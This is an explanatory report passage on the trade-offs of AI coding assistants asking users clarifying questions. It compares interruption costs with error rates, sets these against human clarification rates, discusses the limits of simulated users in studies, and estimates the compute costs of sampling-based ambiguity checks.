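The figure of 2 minutes per question may be far too low. If the user also loses 10 minutes of concentration to each interruption, the break-even chance of error in the first example rises from 6.7% to 40%. Asking several questions at once may reduce the lost time, since the user has to stop only once. But a long list takes more effort to read, and the answer to the first question may make some of the others unnecessary.

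People don't often ask each other for clarification. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person follows another's instructions. If these figures are comparable, the detector that asks about 26 of every 100 requests asks more than twice as often as a person following instructions.

The training studies and coding benchmarks described here used simulated or scripted users, who don't get tired or annoyed. Deng and colleagues mention fatigue as a reason to ask less, but they count questions and steps rather than measuring fatigue. The number of questions is only a rough guide to the burden on the user, because one question about a technical trade-off may take longer to answer than five about file names.

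Simulated users also usually have the correct answer in front of them, but they still make mistakes. In the SWE-Clar experiments, a second model reviewed 4,418 draft replies from the simulated client and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of those were wrong, nearly 7% of all the replies, and the review corrected most of them. A real client has no such reviewer and may not have decided what they want. Even the real people who answered ClarifyGPT's questions could look up the expected results.

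Li, Wang and colleagues found some evidence about when to ask in the original conversations between the real clients and freelancers behind their tasks. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up within the first quarter of the conversation. This fits their finding that agents did better when they asked before coding, though the clients may also have been easier to reach at the start.

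### What checking costs

Deciding whether to ask also costs money on every request, including clear ones. Retraining a model several times, or training one to ask, is a one-off cost. Li, Wu and Meng trained their model to ask in about 22 hours on eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Sampling several answers, running programs on test inputs and generating clarified versions of a question all add to the cost of each request.

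By Richter and Papadakis's estimates, sampling ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about 3 cents per task, and the 300 samples needed to catch rare readings reliably cost about $1.03. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, a 2-minute question costs $1. Ten samples are then a cheap way to avoid needless questions, but 300 cost slightly more than asking.
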